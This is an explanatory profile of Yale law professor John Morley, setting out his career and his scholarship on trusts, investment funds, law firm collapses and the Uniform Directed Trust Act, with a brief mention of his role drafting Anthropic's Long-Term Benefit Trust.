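# John Morley: Yale Law School scholar of trusts and organizational law

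## Who is John Morley, and what posts has Morley held?

John Morley is an American legal scholar who holds the Augustus E. Lines professorship at Yale Law School. He studies organizational law, which governs the arrangements people use to hold property and do business together, such as corporations, trusts and law firms. Much of his research concerns investment funds, such as mutual funds and hedge funds, in which a separate management company runs a pool of investors' money.

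Outside law schools, Morley is now mentioned mainly in connection with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Morley was the primary drafter of the trust agreement and has been the Trust's principal legal counsel since its founding in 2023, according to *Prof. John Morley*, a biography on TalksOnLaw, a site that offers courses for lawyers.

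### Education and early career

Morley studied economics and political science at the University of Utah, where he earned a Bachelor of Science in 2003. He graduated summa cum laude and held a full-tuition scholarship, according to *John D. Morley*, his profile in Justia's lawyer directory. He also won the Philo S. Bennett Award for the best undergraduate thesis in political science.

He went on to Yale Law School and received his J.D., the standard American law degree, in 2006. In his last year, 2005–06, he was essays editor of the student-edited *Yale Law Journal*. He also reached the semifinals of the school's moot court, a competition in which students argue mock appeals.

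Morley worked only briefly in full-time private practice, as an associate in the corporate and securities group at Covington & Burling, a large law firm, in New York in 2006–07. Lawyers in such groups advise companies on raising money, selling shares and meeting the disclosure rules that follow.

From 2007 to 2010 Morley was back at Yale as an associate research scholar and as the John R. Raben/Sullivan & Cromwell Executive Director of the law school's Center for the Study of Corporate Law. Yale set up the center in 1999 to promote teaching and research in business law, and its staff organize lectures, workshops and an annual roundtable. Morley spent much of his last two years there researching mutual fund regulation. Seal (2010) reported in *Business Law Scholar Joins Faculty*, an article for alumni of the University of Virginia School of Law, that he had finished two papers and begun a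 third by the autumn of 2010.

Virginia had hired him that July. In his first year he taught trusts and estates, securities regulation and business associations, nearly the same subjects he teaches now. In 2012 the school made him director of its Law & Business Program, which brings business analysis into law classes.

### Return to Yale

Morley joined the Yale faculty on July 1, 2013, as an associate professor. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2013) described him as an "investment management expert" and listed his research interests as mutual fund regulation, trusts and estates, and corporate governance (who controls a company and how they answer to its owners). Justia lists him as an associate professor until 2016 and as a professor of law after that.

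Morley received the Lines chair, an endowed professorship funded by income from a gift to the university, in 2024. Yale gave chairs to two other members of the law faculty at about the same time, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2024): Fiona Doherty, who founded a criminal justice clinic, and David Schleicher, who works on local government. Yale Law School's *Administration and Faculty* for the 2026–27 academic year still lists Morley with the title.

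Others now run the corporate law center, but Morley remains involved as a member of its executive committee, according to Yale Law School's *Lecture Programs and Other Academic Opportunities*.

His main role outside Yale is with the Global Corporate Governance Colloquia, a yearly conference where scholars of law and finance discuss new research. Twelve universities in the Americas, Asia and Europe take part, along with the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), a research network in Brussels that organizes the meetings. The conferences are mostly for academics, and attendance is capped at 75. ECGI's *Global Corporate Governance Colloquia forges ahead its second phase* (2023) listed Morley among the scholars who took over leadership of the colloquia from most of the founding directors. Henry Hansmann, a senior colleague at Yale, was one of the founders who stepped down.

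Morley has since become chair of the board, according to GCGC's *About us*. The board has 14 directors, one from each university and two from the institute, and each has one vote. They set the overall direction of the conferences and appoint the committees that choose the papers. The chair passes between regions every two years. Yale is due to host the meeting in 2027.

Morley served as reporter, or lead drafter, for the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model statute that 22 states have adopted. He also co-hosts TalksOnLaw's *New Law Order*, a podcast about large law firms and the technology that is changing them.

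### Trusts and Estates: how a trust works

Morley has taught four main subjects at Yale, and two of them supply most of the ideas a reader needs to follow his work.

Trusts and Estates is about how people pass on property, especially at death. A typical syllabus, such as Harvard Law School's for *Trusts and Estates*, starts with what happens when someone dies without a will, then covers wills, transfers that avoid the probate courts, and finally trusts.

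A trust is a legal arrangement in which one party holds and manages property for a beneficiary or a stated purpose. In an invented example, Ruth has $600,000 in savings and shares and wants to use it for the education of two grandchildren, aged nine and twelve. She could give them the money, but children cannot manage it, and an eighteen-year-old might spend it in a year. She could give it to her brother Daniel and ask him to look after it, but the money would then be his, and the children would have only his promise to rely on.

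So Ruth signs a trust agreement and transfers the property to Daniel as trustee. Under the agreement, he must pay for school and university and divide whatever is left when the younger grandchild turns thirty.

Ruth is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and puts property into it. Daniel, as trustee, holds legal title. The accounts are in his name as trustee, and the bank and the broker take their instructions from him. He controls the property for the benefit of the grandchildren, who are the beneficiaries.

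That arrangement would be dangerous if Daniel could do as he liked, but he has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose. Loyalty means he may not buy the trust's shares for himself or lend its money to his own restaurant, ordinarily even at a fair price, unless the agreement, the beneficiaries or a court permits it. He must also invest sensibly and keep proper accounts, and it would be unwise to put the whole $600,000 into one company.

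If Daniel breaks these duties, the grandchildren can sue him, with an adult acting for them while they are young. A judge can order him to repay the loss out of his own pocket and can remove him as trustee. Fiduciary duty works only if someone has the right to complain and is likely to do so, and in a family trust that person is usually a beneficiary.

Ruth may have less power than people expect. If she has made the trust irrevocable, she cannot take the money back or overrule Daniel just because she has changed her mind about private schools. If she wants a continuing say, the agreement has to give her one from the start.

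In an ordinary trust, the trustee holds the assets, invests them, decides on payments and handles the administration, according to TalksOnLaw's *A New Direction for Directed Trusts*. Ruth might prefer to divide these jobs. Daniel could hold the property while a friend who knows the markets chose the investments. Lawyers call that a directed trust, and Morley helped draft the statute on such trusts.

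### Business Organizations: how a corporation differs

Business Organizations is the basic course on companies. When Morley taught it in the fall of 2015, it dealt mainly with publicly traded corporations and the conflicts within them, either between shareholders and managers or among shareholders. It also covered mergers, insider trading, contested board elections and some partnership law. The course emphasized Delaware law because so many large American companies incorporate there.

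Founders create a corporation by filing a charter with a state. The corporation is then a legal person that can own property and sign contracts in its own name, so nobody has to hold title on its behalf. People who put in money receive shares. Shareholders elect a board of directors but do not run the business. The board appoints the executives and votes on the largest decisions. Directors owe fiduciary duties, much as trustees do, but they must also stand for election.

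If Ruth had instead put the $600,000 into a corporation and given each grandchild half the shares, Daniel could have sat on the board and invested the money exactly as before. But once both grandchildren were adults, they could have agreed to vote him out, elect themselves, close the company and split the cash. The younger might have been only eighteen then, and Ruth meant the money to last until that grandchild turned thirty. Under the trust, they would ordinarily have no such vote. To remove Daniel, they would have to show a judge good reason, such as a serious breach of his duties.

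A corporation suits people who want the owners to be able to change course, while a trust suits someone who wants to fix a purpose and protect it from later changes of mind, including the beneficiaries'. The drawback of a trust is that a mediocre but loyal trustee can be very hard to remove.

A drafter can depart a long way from these starting points. A charter can create several classes of shares with unequal votes, or give one class the right to choose particular directors. A trust agreement can let a named person replace the trustee without going to court. Much of the skill in this kind of law lies in deciding who should have the power to choose the people in charge and drafting enforceable terms that grant it.

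### The other courses, and the question behind them

Morley's other two subjects concern outside investment in organizations. Securities Regulation, which Yale Law School listed him as teaching in spring 2020, covers the rules for selling and trading investments such as shares and bonds, especially what a company must disclose to buyers. ECGI also credits him with a course on investment management regulation, the law of investment funds and the firms that run them. A mutual fund does not quite match either of the forms in Ruth's story, because its investors own the pool of money while its managers work for a different company. Morley discusses this separation as the "divided structure" in TalksOnLaw's *Mutual Funds Structure and Risk*.

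Morley treats family trusts, public companies and mutual funds as versions of the same problem, though many lawyers spend a career in just one of these areas. His ECGI biography describes his fund research as one application of a broader interest in the law and economics of organization, a field whose scholars study the incentives that legal rules create. TalksOnLaw describes the common question as how the law "encourages and discourages cooperation."

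People who would all gain from pooling their property often have good reasons not to. The person in charge might steal or be lazy. One member might pull out at the worst moment, or run up debts that put the common property at risk. A legal rule can remove one of these fears and so make a joint venture possible. Ruth can hand $600,000 to Daniel partly because she knows a court would hold him to the agreement. But such rules can go too far. If judges made trustees pay for every investment that lost money, however sensible it had looked at the time, Ruth's grandchildren would be no safer, because Daniel would have turned the job down.

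## What has Morley argued about investment funds and law firms?

Much of Morley's research is about people who are free to leave, unlike the grandchildren in Ruth's trust, who cannot withdraw their money. Investors in most funds may withdraw their money, and partners in an American law firm may join a competitor and take clients with them. Morley argues that this freedom protects fund investors but can destroy a law firm.

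### Funds and the companies that run them

In *The Separation of Funds and Managers*, a 2014 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Morley argued that the way an investment fund is organized matters more than what it owns. Mutual funds, hedge funds and private equity funds all keep the investments in one legal entity, the fund, while a separate management company with different owners has the staff, offices and brand.

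The management company usually exists before the fund. It sets up the fund, has it sign a contract that puts the company in charge for a fee, and then looks for investors. It can do this many times, and the largest companies run thousands of funds.

Suppose a fund holds $1 billion and pays its management company an annual fee of 0.5%, or $5 million. If the company spends $3 million on salaries and rent, its owners keep the other $2 million. If it spends $7 million, they lose $2 million. The fund's investors pay $5 million either way. If the management company borrows heavily and goes bankrupt, its lenders have no claim on the fund's $1 billion. When Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual failed in 2008, their creditors could not seize the assets of the funds they managed.

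Investors give up a lot in return. In a typical hedge fund, they cannot dismiss the management company even if they all want to. Jack Bogle, who founded the fund company Vanguard, spent years attacking the separation because it denies investors both control of their managers and a share of the managers' profits. In the late 1990s he predicted that separately owned management companies for mutual funds would disappear within 25 years, but they have not.

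Morley replied that investors are better off without those rights, because they resemble customers more than shareholders. Someone who dislikes Pepsi can buy Coke and doesn't need a vote at PepsiCo.

Investors also want a particular kind of risk. Someone who buys a fund that tracks the 500 companies in the S&P 500 does not want to bet on office rents and health insurance as well. Morley wrote that if the fund employed its own staff, it would in effect become an "S&P 501" fund.

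The separation also lets one company run many funds and spread its costs among them. That creates constant conflicts of interest, since a manager who finds a bargain must decide which fund gets it. If the investors in every fund had votes in the management company, the largest group could vote to give itself the bargain. Morley compared the manager's choice to PepsiCo's decision whether to put a limited supply of good corn into Doritos or cola. Cola drinkers may lose out, but they can buy another brand.

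Vanguard is the obvious counterexample because its funds own the management company. Morley thought the difference was mostly formal. Vanguard's board has wide discretion over how to divide costs among the funds, so owning the company's shares gives a fund no fixed claim to profits. An unhappy investor will also still withdraw before trying to organize a vote. These points rebut the claim that Vanguard's customers control it, but they are a weaker reply to Bogle's complaint about profits, since a company with no outside shareholders to pay may still be able to charge less. Morley acknowledged that Vanguard, which says it runs its funds at cost, may work much like a nonprofit.

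### Why investors leave instead of voting

Morley's argument about exit rights began in *Taking Exit Rights Seriously* (2010), which he wrote with Quinn Curtis, then a doctoral student in finance at Yale. Morley and Curtis asked why mutual fund shareholders almost never use the powers that federal law gives them. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, these shareholders can vote on directors and fee changes, and they can sue a manager for charging too much.

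Courts and scholars had mostly argued about whether competition among funds was strong enough to make these protections unnecessary. Morley and Curtis thought the answer hardly mattered because of how mutual funds set their prices. An investor leaves a mutual fund by selling the shares back to the fund, rather than to another investor, at net asset value, which is the investor's portion of what the fund owns that day. That price does not reflect the fund's future fees.

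Imagine two funds with identical portfolios, one charging 0.5% a year and the other 1.5%. An investor with $50,000 in the expensive fund could campaign for a lower fee and, if the campaign worked perfectly, save $500 a year. Or the investor could take out the $50,000, put it in the cheaper fund and save the same $500 without persuading anybody. (Tax on past gains may make the move less attractive.)

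Shareholders in an ordinary company cannot avoid a loss this way. If the company announces that its costs will rise, the share price drops at once, before they can sell. A large shareholder may therefore do better by keeping its shares and campaigning for change, since a successful campaign pushes the price back up.

The argument holds even if some funds are bad deals, because an investor needs to find only one competitive fund of the right type. It also holds for large, well-informed investors, since a large pension fund has even less trouble moving its money. In the 2014 article, Morley wrote that he knew of no director election that shareholders had contested in the roughly ninety-year history of mutual funds.

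Morley and Curtis also found that exit distorts the other protections. When shareholders win a lawsuit over fees, the money goes to the fund, so people who overpaid for years and then left get nothing, while someone who joined last week benefits. The prospect of a payout can also encourage investors to stay in an expensive fund.

They wanted regulators to treat mutual funds more like consumer products, with rules that apply automatically or that help people move their money. They acknowledged that passive investors are harder to protect in a mutual fund than in an ordinary company. In an ordinary company, a passive shareholder benefits when a more active one forces a change. In a mutual fund, the active investors have already left, so nobody pushes for change on behalf of those who never check their fees. Exit rights help these investors least, which makes the case for product-style rules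 strongest for them.

### What happens when exit is harder

Hedge funds usually let investors withdraw only once a month or once a quarter, and often bar withdrawals of new money for an initial period. Private equity funds do not allow withdrawals, so their investors wait five to ten years, sometimes longer, until the fund sells its holdings and pays out the proceeds. If being able to withdraw makes up for investors' lack of control, private equity investors would seem to have a poor bargain.

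Morley answered that his claim was that investors get more of other protections where exit is weaker, not that exit was perfect. Private equity contracts contain much more detail about what the manager may buy than hedge fund contracts do. They often let investors close the fund if key people leave, and they restrict the manager from running a similar fund at the same time. Many also provide for an advisory board of investors that can veto certain conflicted deals. Managers also need a good record because they will want to raise another fund in a few years. Morley added that even a slow or costly exit makes a vote less valuable than it would be with no exit.

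Performance pay also helps. Hedge fund and private equity managers often receive about 20% of the gains, or $20 million on a $100 million profit, and many must invest their own money alongside their clients'. The incentive is lopsided because managers usually do not share losses in the same way. Mutual funds, which investors can leave most easily, rarely charge large performance fees.

Closed-end funds are separate from their managers, but their investors can leave only by selling their shares on the stock exchange, where the shares tend to trade for less than the underlying assets are worth. Morley took this discount as a sign that investors dislike having neither control nor a real exit, though he noted that economists have debated its causes for decades. He also pointed to similar Swedish companies that employ their own managers and tend not to trade at a discount.

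Morley's argument explains well why contracts differ between kinds of funds, but it is weaker evidence that investors in any particular private equity fund have enough protection. He based his account of the industry on experience, conversations with practitioners and a model contract for each type of fund, and he did not try to measure how well investors did under different terms.

### The legal definition of a fund, and the SPAC lawsuits

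If a fund is defined by its organization, the law is wrong to identify funds by their assets. One test in the 1940 Act treats a company as a fund if securities make up more than 40% of its assets, excluding cash and government bonds. Morley complained that this catches businesses nobody thinks of as funds. He had once advised a young drug company that raised money for years of research and put it in corporate bonds, which made it look like a bond fund on paper. Microsoft also needed a special exemption in 1988.

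He proposed that a company should also have to separate funds and managers to count as an investment fund. Many of the Act's rules make sense only for such companies. For example, regulating conflicts among a manager's many funds serves little purpose if the manager works for just one. He also wanted lighter rules for mutual funds than for closed-end funds, whose investors cannot withdraw.

In 2021 Morley litigated the question of what counts as a fund. He and Robert J. Jackson Jr., a law professor at New York University and former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), represented an investor named George Assad in suing three special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs. A SPAC sells shares to the public before it has any business, holds the cash, and looks for a private company to buy. According to the law firm Goodwin (2021), the three were Pershing Square Tontine Holdings,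 GO Acquisition Corp. and E.Merge Technology Acquisition Corp. The first, set up by the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, had raised about $4 billion and was the largest SPAC ever.

The suits did not rely on the 40% test, which would hardly catch a company whose money sits in government bonds. They used another part of the Act, which covers any company engaged primarily in "investing, reinvesting or trading in securities." Pershing Square Tontine had bought no business so far, the theory went, and its money was in securities, so it was an unregistered investment company. That would have had expensive consequences. The Act limits how such companies pay insiders, and *PSTH Lawsuit* (2021), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, explained that the warrants given to the SPAC's sponsor and directors would then have been unlawful compensation. (A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price.)

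Two days after the first suit, Ackman told shareholders that he might unwind the company, according to Katten (2021), another law firm. On August 27, 49 law firms responded to the suits in a joint statement, which appears in Paul Hastings' *49 of the Nation's Leading Law Firms Respond to Investment Company Act Lawsuits* (2021). They wrote that a SPAC's main business is finding a company and merging with it, and that it holds Treasury bills and money market funds only while it looks. They added that SEC staff had reviewed more than 1,000 SPAC offerings over two decades without treating the SPACs as investment companies. By September 2, more than 60 firms had signed, according to Winston & Strawn (2021).

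The firms' argument resembles the one Morley had made for the drug company, which was also holding securities until it needed the money. But the drug company was doing its own research. A SPAC has little to do until it finds a target, and it depends on a sponsor with different owners, so it more closely resembles a fund with a separate manager. The SEC staff's long practice strongly supported the firms' position, although it could not settle what the statute means.

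On March 30, 2022, the SEC proposed new rules and expressed concern that some SPACs might be investment companies. Two weeks later, Assad's lawyers told the court there was "no doubt" Ackman's SPAC would be illegal under the proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ackman SPAC Illegal Under Proposed SEC Rule, Investor Claims* (2022). A proposed rule does not bind a judge, and the judge never had to decide the case. Pershing Square Tontine announced that it would close and return its investors' money, and in July 2022 Assad agreed to drop the suit, Law360 reported.

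### Why law firms collapse

Investors can leave a mutual fund without hurting those who stay, as long as the fund pays them the right price. Morley's 2014 article gives a simple example of a fund paying the wrong price. A fund with $100 and 100 shares should pay $1 a share. If it pays $2, it will run out of money after redeeming half the shares, so every investor will want to redeem first. Something like this happened to the Reserve Primary Fund in the financial crisis, when it offered $1 for shares that were worth less.

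A law firm can face the same rush. In *Why Law Firms Collapse* (*The Business Lawyer*, winter 2019–20), Morley called it a "partner run," after a run on a bank. He wanted to explain why large law firms often go from apparent health to liquidation within months, while airlines and carmakers go bankrupt and keep operating. Brobeck, Phleger & Harrison, a San Francisco firm, earned about $64 million in 2002 and dissolved in February 2003.

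His explanation is that the partners own the firm and are paid from its profits. Suppose a firm has 100 partners who each bring in $1.6 million a year, and $60 million in costs that it cannot quickly cut. Its profit is $100 million, or $1 million per partner. If 40 partners leave with their clients, the other 60 bring in $96 million and the costs stay the same. Profit falls to $36 million, or $600,000 per partner, so the partners who stayed earn 40% less for the same work.

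The run can start well before that. If a competitor would pay any partner $900,000, nobody has a financial reason to leave at first. But once 15 have left for other reasons, the remaining 85 earn about $894,000 each, and all of them have a financial reason to leave. The firm would still make a profit with only 38 partners, so a collapsing firm can look healthy in its accounts.

Salaried lawyers have less reason to leave quickly, because the firm may keep paying them in full while profits fall. Partners also have money invested in the firm, which must return it when they leave. Howrey, a firm that failed in 2011, paid departed partners more than $113 million in its last full year, when its revenue was $262 million.

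American ethics rules make matters worse by forbidding firms to restrict where their lawyers work next. Some rules on debt also make matters worse. If a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors can often recover profits that it paid to partners while it was insolvent. A partner who left ten months before the bankruptcy may have to return much less than one who stayed to the end.

Another rule, named after the 1984 California case *Jewel v. Boxer*, used to punish loyalty even more directly. Partners who stayed until a firm dissolved owed it the profits from cases they finished elsewhere, while partners who left a day earlier could owe nothing. Morley made this point in a brief to the California Supreme Court in a dispute over the failed firm Heller Ehrman. In 2018 the court held that the doctrine does not cover work billed by the hour. Morley wrote that the court expressly relied on his brief. In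 the passage he quoted, the court credits the argument to "amici," the outside parties who filed briefs, without naming any of them.

To test the theory, Morley reviewed 37 law firm collapses since 1988. The 16 firms for which he had figures on partner moves lost an average of 11% of their partners in the final six months. Similar firms that survived had no such jump in departures. The true losses were probably larger, because the database recorded a move only when the partner joined another large firm. Morley relied on interviews and court records as evidence that one departure caused the next, since the figures show only that departures speed up before a collapse.

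Morley's best comparison is Slater and Gordon, a law firm in Australia and Britain that had sold shares to the public. It ran up $741 million in debt after a disastrous acquisition and became insolvent in 2015, but it kept paying its lawyers. In 2017 it gave 95% of its equity to hedge funds that had bought its debts, and it survived. Morley argued that partners who owned the equity would have left before anyone could take it from them. He conceded that one firm is not a controlled experiment. Slater and Gordon also did mainly personal injury and other consumer work, and its clients may have been less attached to particular lawyers than clients of large corporate firms are.

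Allowing outside investors to own law firms would reduce the danger, and so would letting firms restrict departures, as British firms already can. Morley took no position on whether either change would be worth its other drawbacks. He was firmer in advising firms to waive claims under the *Jewel* doctrine while still solvent and to return departing partners' capital over several years. He also gave unusual weight to friendship and trust. In 2014 the chairman of Patton Boggs, a struggling Washington firm, asked the partners to promise to stay. No court would have enforced the promise, but about 90% agreed, and enough of them remained for the firm to complete a merger.

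Morley has since discussed the subject for practicing lawyers on the *New Law Order* podcast and in *Why Law Firms Implode*, a TalksOnLaw interview recorded in 2023. In the interview, he explained that a firm can report a profit and still be losing money in the sense that matters most to its partners, if they could earn more elsewhere.

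## How did trusts do the work of corporations, and how has Morley helped change trust law?

A dock company cannot let its investors withdraw their money the way a mutual fund does, because it would have to sell its wharves to pay them. It needs a legal form that keeps its property together as its owners change. American law students usually learn that the corporation met this need. They first study the partnership and its defects, then the corporation as the solution.

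In *The Common Law Corporation*, a 2016 essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, Morley argued that businesses could use a business trust, which holds the property of a business for its investors, to get nearly all of the legal powers that scholars had thought only a corporation could provide. One is limited liability, which prevents creditors of a business from seizing its owners' personal assets. Another is entity shielding, which prevents an owner's personal creditors from seizing the assets of the business. The others are shares that owners can sell and the power to sue as one body.

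Until 1844 an English business could become a corporation only through a royal charter or its own act of Parliament, which was expensive and open to political obstruction. Anyone could set up a trust without the government's permission.

### A dock company without a charter

In 1830, a hundred investors might each have put £100 into a London dock. Without a corporate charter, they could have signed a deed making three respected local men trustees, who would hold the wharf, cranes and warehouses for all the investors.

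In an ordinary partnership, all hundred investors would have to sign whenever the company bought or sold a warehouse. If one of them left or died, the partnership would dissolve unless the partners had agreed otherwise. With a trust, only the three trustees have to sign. A trust can also have beneficiaries who can't yet be named, such as unborn grandchildren, so it can have future shareholders too. An investor who needs cash can sell her share to a neighbor without interrupting the business. Morley found evidence of such trading in the Bubble Act of 1720, in which Parliament banned unchartered companies from issuing "transferrable" stock. Parliament would have had little reason to ban such stock if nobody could issue it. The authorities rarely enforced the ban, and Parliament repealed it in 1825.

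Suppose that one investor, a brewer, goes bankrupt. His creditors can take his share in the company but not the company's cranes, because the trustees legally own them. A bankrupt trustee's personal creditors cannot take them either. The investors could not have arranged this by contract alone, since the brewer's creditors would never have signed it.

An investor who wanted out would also find it hard to force a sale of the dock. In *Van Sandau v. Moore*, an 1826 case, a shareholder who wanted to dissolve a company had to serve legal papers on each of its 300 shareholders, which proved impossible. Some historians have cited the case as evidence that the English courts worked badly. Morley thought the rule made sense because it kept the company's capital in place.

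His eighteenth-century evidence on this point is thinner, because he had to infer from long leases and large investments that companies expected to keep their money. An 1832 treatise he quoted also leaves some doubt. Under the rule it described, partners could decide in advance what would end their firm, "except in cases of bankruptcy" or felony, and bankruptcy is when an owner's creditors seek assets.

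Lawsuits posed a different problem because the courts of equity, which enforced trusts, required everyone with an interest in a case to join it. If a shipowner refused to pay the dock's fees, all hundred investors would in theory have had to take part. But judges usually let a few people represent the rest when there were too many to bring to court. In *Meux v. Maltby* (1818), a judge applied this exception to a real dock company whose property was held in trust. By 1840 the American judge Joseph Story was devoting four pages of his treatise to the general rule and 127 to the exceptions.

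Modern historians had relied heavily on an official 1837 report that described such lawsuits as a serious obstacle for unchartered companies. Morley found that the report was based mainly on lawyers' anecdotes and cited none of the main cases to the contrary.

### Limited liability, the weak point

At first, shareholders in a business trust had limited liability almost by accident, because trustees signed contracts in their own names and so creditors sued the trustees. The earliest reported case concerned a London water company that Thomas Houghton had divided into 900 shares at £10 each. The city had promised a pipe that would carry nineteen tons of water an hour, but it carried only six. The company stopped paying rent, and the city sued. In 1701 and 1702 the courts held the trustees responsible and refused to pass the debt on to the shareholders.

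In about the 1820s, courts began to treat these companies as partnerships, which made every shareholder liable for the debts. An investor in the 1830 dock could therefore have lost her house as well as her £100. The House of Lords began to restore protection in 1860, and Massachusetts courts later gave it to shareholders who let the trustees run the business. By 1925, shareholders there could elect the trustees without becoming liable. Courts in Texas, Florida, Kentucky and Louisiana refused to follow Massachusetts.

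Companies could fill much of the gap by contract. A lender might agree to be repaid only from the trust's property, and such clauses had become standard in America by the early twentieth century. To see how well they worked, Morley studied the crash of 1929, which ruined most closed-end investment funds. Many of those funds were trusts with large debts. Federal investigators wrote thousands of pages about the collapse and reported no case in which a shareholder had to pay a fund's debts.

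However, a contract does not bind people who never agreed to it. A passerby hit by a barrel from one of the dock's cranes would not have waived any claims, and neither would the tax authorities. In Morley's view, these risks were small before the twentieth century, when injury suits were uncommon and taxes on companies were low. They are a stronger reason to prefer a corporation today.

### How common were business trusts?

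Morley's best numbers come from an official count in 1845, the year after Parliament made incorporation available by simple registration. The count covered 966 business companies in England with more than 25 shareholders. Only 84 were clearly corporations. Morley counted the other 882 as trusts, a ratio of more than ten to one.

That count rests partly on an assumption, because the official list did not always state how a company was organized. The assumption is reasonable, since the historians Mark Freeman, Robin Pearson and James Taylor found that 209 of the 224 unincorporated companies they examined from the period held their property through trustees.

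The 1844 law forced most large new companies to incorporate but made it optional for existing ones. Only four of the 882 existing companies incorporated. Doing so cost £5 and required them to hire an auditor and disclose their shareholders' names. Morley concluded that companies did not think the benefits of incorporation were worth even that much trouble. But incorporation did not yet bring limited liability, which Parliament added to the general law only in the mid-1850s, so the figure is much better evidence about the corporation of 1844 than about the modern one.

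A later English law, passed in 1862, required any business of more than twenty people to incorporate. Judges counted only the trustees, so a dock with three trustees and a hundred shareholders could remain a trust.

In the United States, trusts remained popular into the 1920s because state corporation laws were restrictive. Some capped the amount of capital a corporation could raise or prevented it from owning land. Businesspeople used trusts to run hotels, cotton mills and at least one golf course. Standard Oil was the most notorious example, and "antitrust" law takes its name from monopolies like it. Morley had no comparable American census, since people could create a trust without filing anything. The court cases and lawyers' manuals he used show that American business trusts existed in many industries, but not what share of businesses used them.

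### Why did anyone want a corporation?

The scholars Morley was answering had serious reasons to think that businesses needed the corporation. He quoted the legal historian Ron Harris, who wrote in 2000 that an unincorporated company "could not offer most of the features" of a corporation. The corporate law scholar Margaret Blair argued in 2003 that nineteenth-century businesses needed the corporation to stop owners and their creditors from pulling capital out. Joshua Getzler, another legal historian, wrote in 2002 that modern industry needed a separate legal person to own the business, and that businesspeople fought for free incorporation until they got it.

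Their best argument is that the law was uncertain for companies without a charter. A corporation had a right to sue, while the dock company had to hope that a judge would apply an exception, and a few judges did not. Courts also changed their minds about whether the company's investors had to pay its debts. In 1808 one court threatened to revive the Bubble Act after decades of neglect. Someone trying to raise money from strangers might well have paid for a charter to avoid this uncertainty.

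Morley admitted that the trust was never a perfect substitute for the corporation, but he mainly disputed how much its defects mattered in practice. The two camps overlapped somewhat, as he credited a 2005 paper by Getzler and Mike Macnair with coming closest to his own argument.

The English legal historian Frederic Maitland anticipated Morley's argument in *The Unincorporated Body*, a talk usually dated to 1902, when he remarked that "we made corporations without troubling king or parliament." Maitland gave few details of how such companies worked, and Morley's essay supplied the case law.

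Morley left for later the questions of why businesses wanted charters, and why governments rationed them, if trusts worked so well. He returned to the subject in 2023 with his Yale colleague Taisu Zhang in *The Modern State and the Rise of the Business Corporation*. This time they counted any business with the main corporate features as a corporation, even if it was legally a trust, and asked what allowed such businesses to spread.

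Zhang and Morley argued that corporations need a strong state. Relatives or guild members who pool their money may be able to keep one another honest, but a hundred strangers need courts that won't favor one of them at the others' expense. China passed a modern corporation law in 1904, but few businesses used it for decades. They attributed this to a Chinese state too weak to enforce the law.

English trusts fit the theory fairly well. They had existed since the Middle Ages but became common in business only in the late 1600s. By then the Court of Chancery, which enforced trusts, had gained authority over rival courts and made its rules more predictable. Even though the dock's founders could operate without a royal charter, they still needed the king's judges to enforce their trust.

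Zhang and Morley acknowledged that their six historical cases could not prove the theory. The theory also better explains why trusts and corporations both spread than why a business would choose one over the other, so much of the 2016 question remains open. *Beyond Profit Motives*, an article published by the *Michigan Law Review*, uses the theory to argue that large corporations should accommodate some of society's interests because they depend on the law for their existence, though that conclusion needs a moral premise as well as a historical one.

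### Directed trusts and the problem of divided power

Some nineteenth-century companies had trustees who held the property but were told to follow the orders of a board of directors. Families now divide power in much the same way through directed trusts.

A parent might want a relative who understands a son's addiction to decide when the son receives money, and a bank to handle the paperwork. The founder of a family business might want to put it in a trust but keep running it. TalksOnLaw reports that such arrangements now make up much of the business of large trust companies.

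Suppose Ruth keeps Daniel as trustee of her grandchildren's money but gives her friend Helen the power to choose the investments. Helen tells Daniel to put everything into one restaurant chain, and the chain fails. Daniel says he only followed instructions, and Helen says she was never a trustee.

State laws gave different and often unclear answers. In *Who's the Boss*, lawyers at McCarter & English raised the possibility that someone could draft a trust so that neither person was accountable. Requiring Daniel to check every decision Helen makes causes trouble too, because he will charge for the extra work and risk, and Ruth will gain little from dividing the jobs. Flubacher (2018) wrote in *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em* that statutes based on two older models had generally failed to make directed trusts work, so lawyers often set up the trusts under another state's law.

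The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, took up the problem. Robert Sitkoff, a trust scholar at Harvard, chaired the drafting committee, and Morley was the lead drafter. State commissioners, trust banks, lawyers and academics worked on the draft for two years, according to the American Law Institute's *Robert Sitkoff Leads Drafting Directed Trust Law*. The commission approved the Uniform Directed Trust Act on July 19, 2017.

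Morley and Sitkoff explained the act to practicing lawyers in *Making Directed Trusts Work* (2018). The act generally places a trustee's duties on whoever holds a trustee's powers. Helen becomes a "trust director," whatever title Ruth gives her, and owes the same fiduciary duties Daniel would owe if he chose the investments. Ruth can relax those duties only as far as she could for a trustee, so she cannot entirely excuse Helen from the duty of loyalty.

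Daniel is a "directed trustee," liable for obeying Helen only if doing so is willful misconduct on his own part. The grandchildren would therefore ordinarily sue Helen over the restaurant chain. Daniel must still carry out her instructions with reasonable care, and he could be liable if he bought shares in the wrong company.

The act leaves much to the person who writes the trust. Morley told TalksOnLaw that it gives drafters enough freedom to create serious problems for themselves. In *Shelton v. Tamposi*, a New Hampshire case, the director in charge of investments came into conflict with the director in charge of payments to beneficiaries. The act does not rank directors, so drafters have to include terms for settling such disputes.

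### How much duty should the trustee keep?

The committee took the willful misconduct standard from Delaware, which had already attracted a lot of directed-trust business. Morley has described the standard as a compromise that both sides criticized.

One objection is that the act requires too little of the trustee. Daniel sees the accounts and may be the first to notice that Helen is investing badly. In the *Rollins* case, a court held that a directed trustee had to warn beneficiaries about directors' poor decisions. The act removes that duty. Trustees and directors must give each other the information they need for their own jobs. But Daniel need not tell the grandchildren that Helen is a bad investor, so if they are young or trusting, they may not find out until the money is gone.

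The opposite objection is that any remaining liability gives a cautious trustee a reason to second-guess the director. In *Directed Trusts* (2020), Richard Nenno of Wilmington Trust, a Delaware trust company, called the act's approach "unsatisfactory" and contrasted it with a "protective" one. Trust companies have an interest in this argument because they are often the ones beneficiaries would sue.

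The act addresses both by leaving beneficiaries someone to hold responsible. That works well if Helen is rich or insured, but if she has no money, a judgment against her may be worth very little, and the grandchildren would much rather have a claim against a bank.

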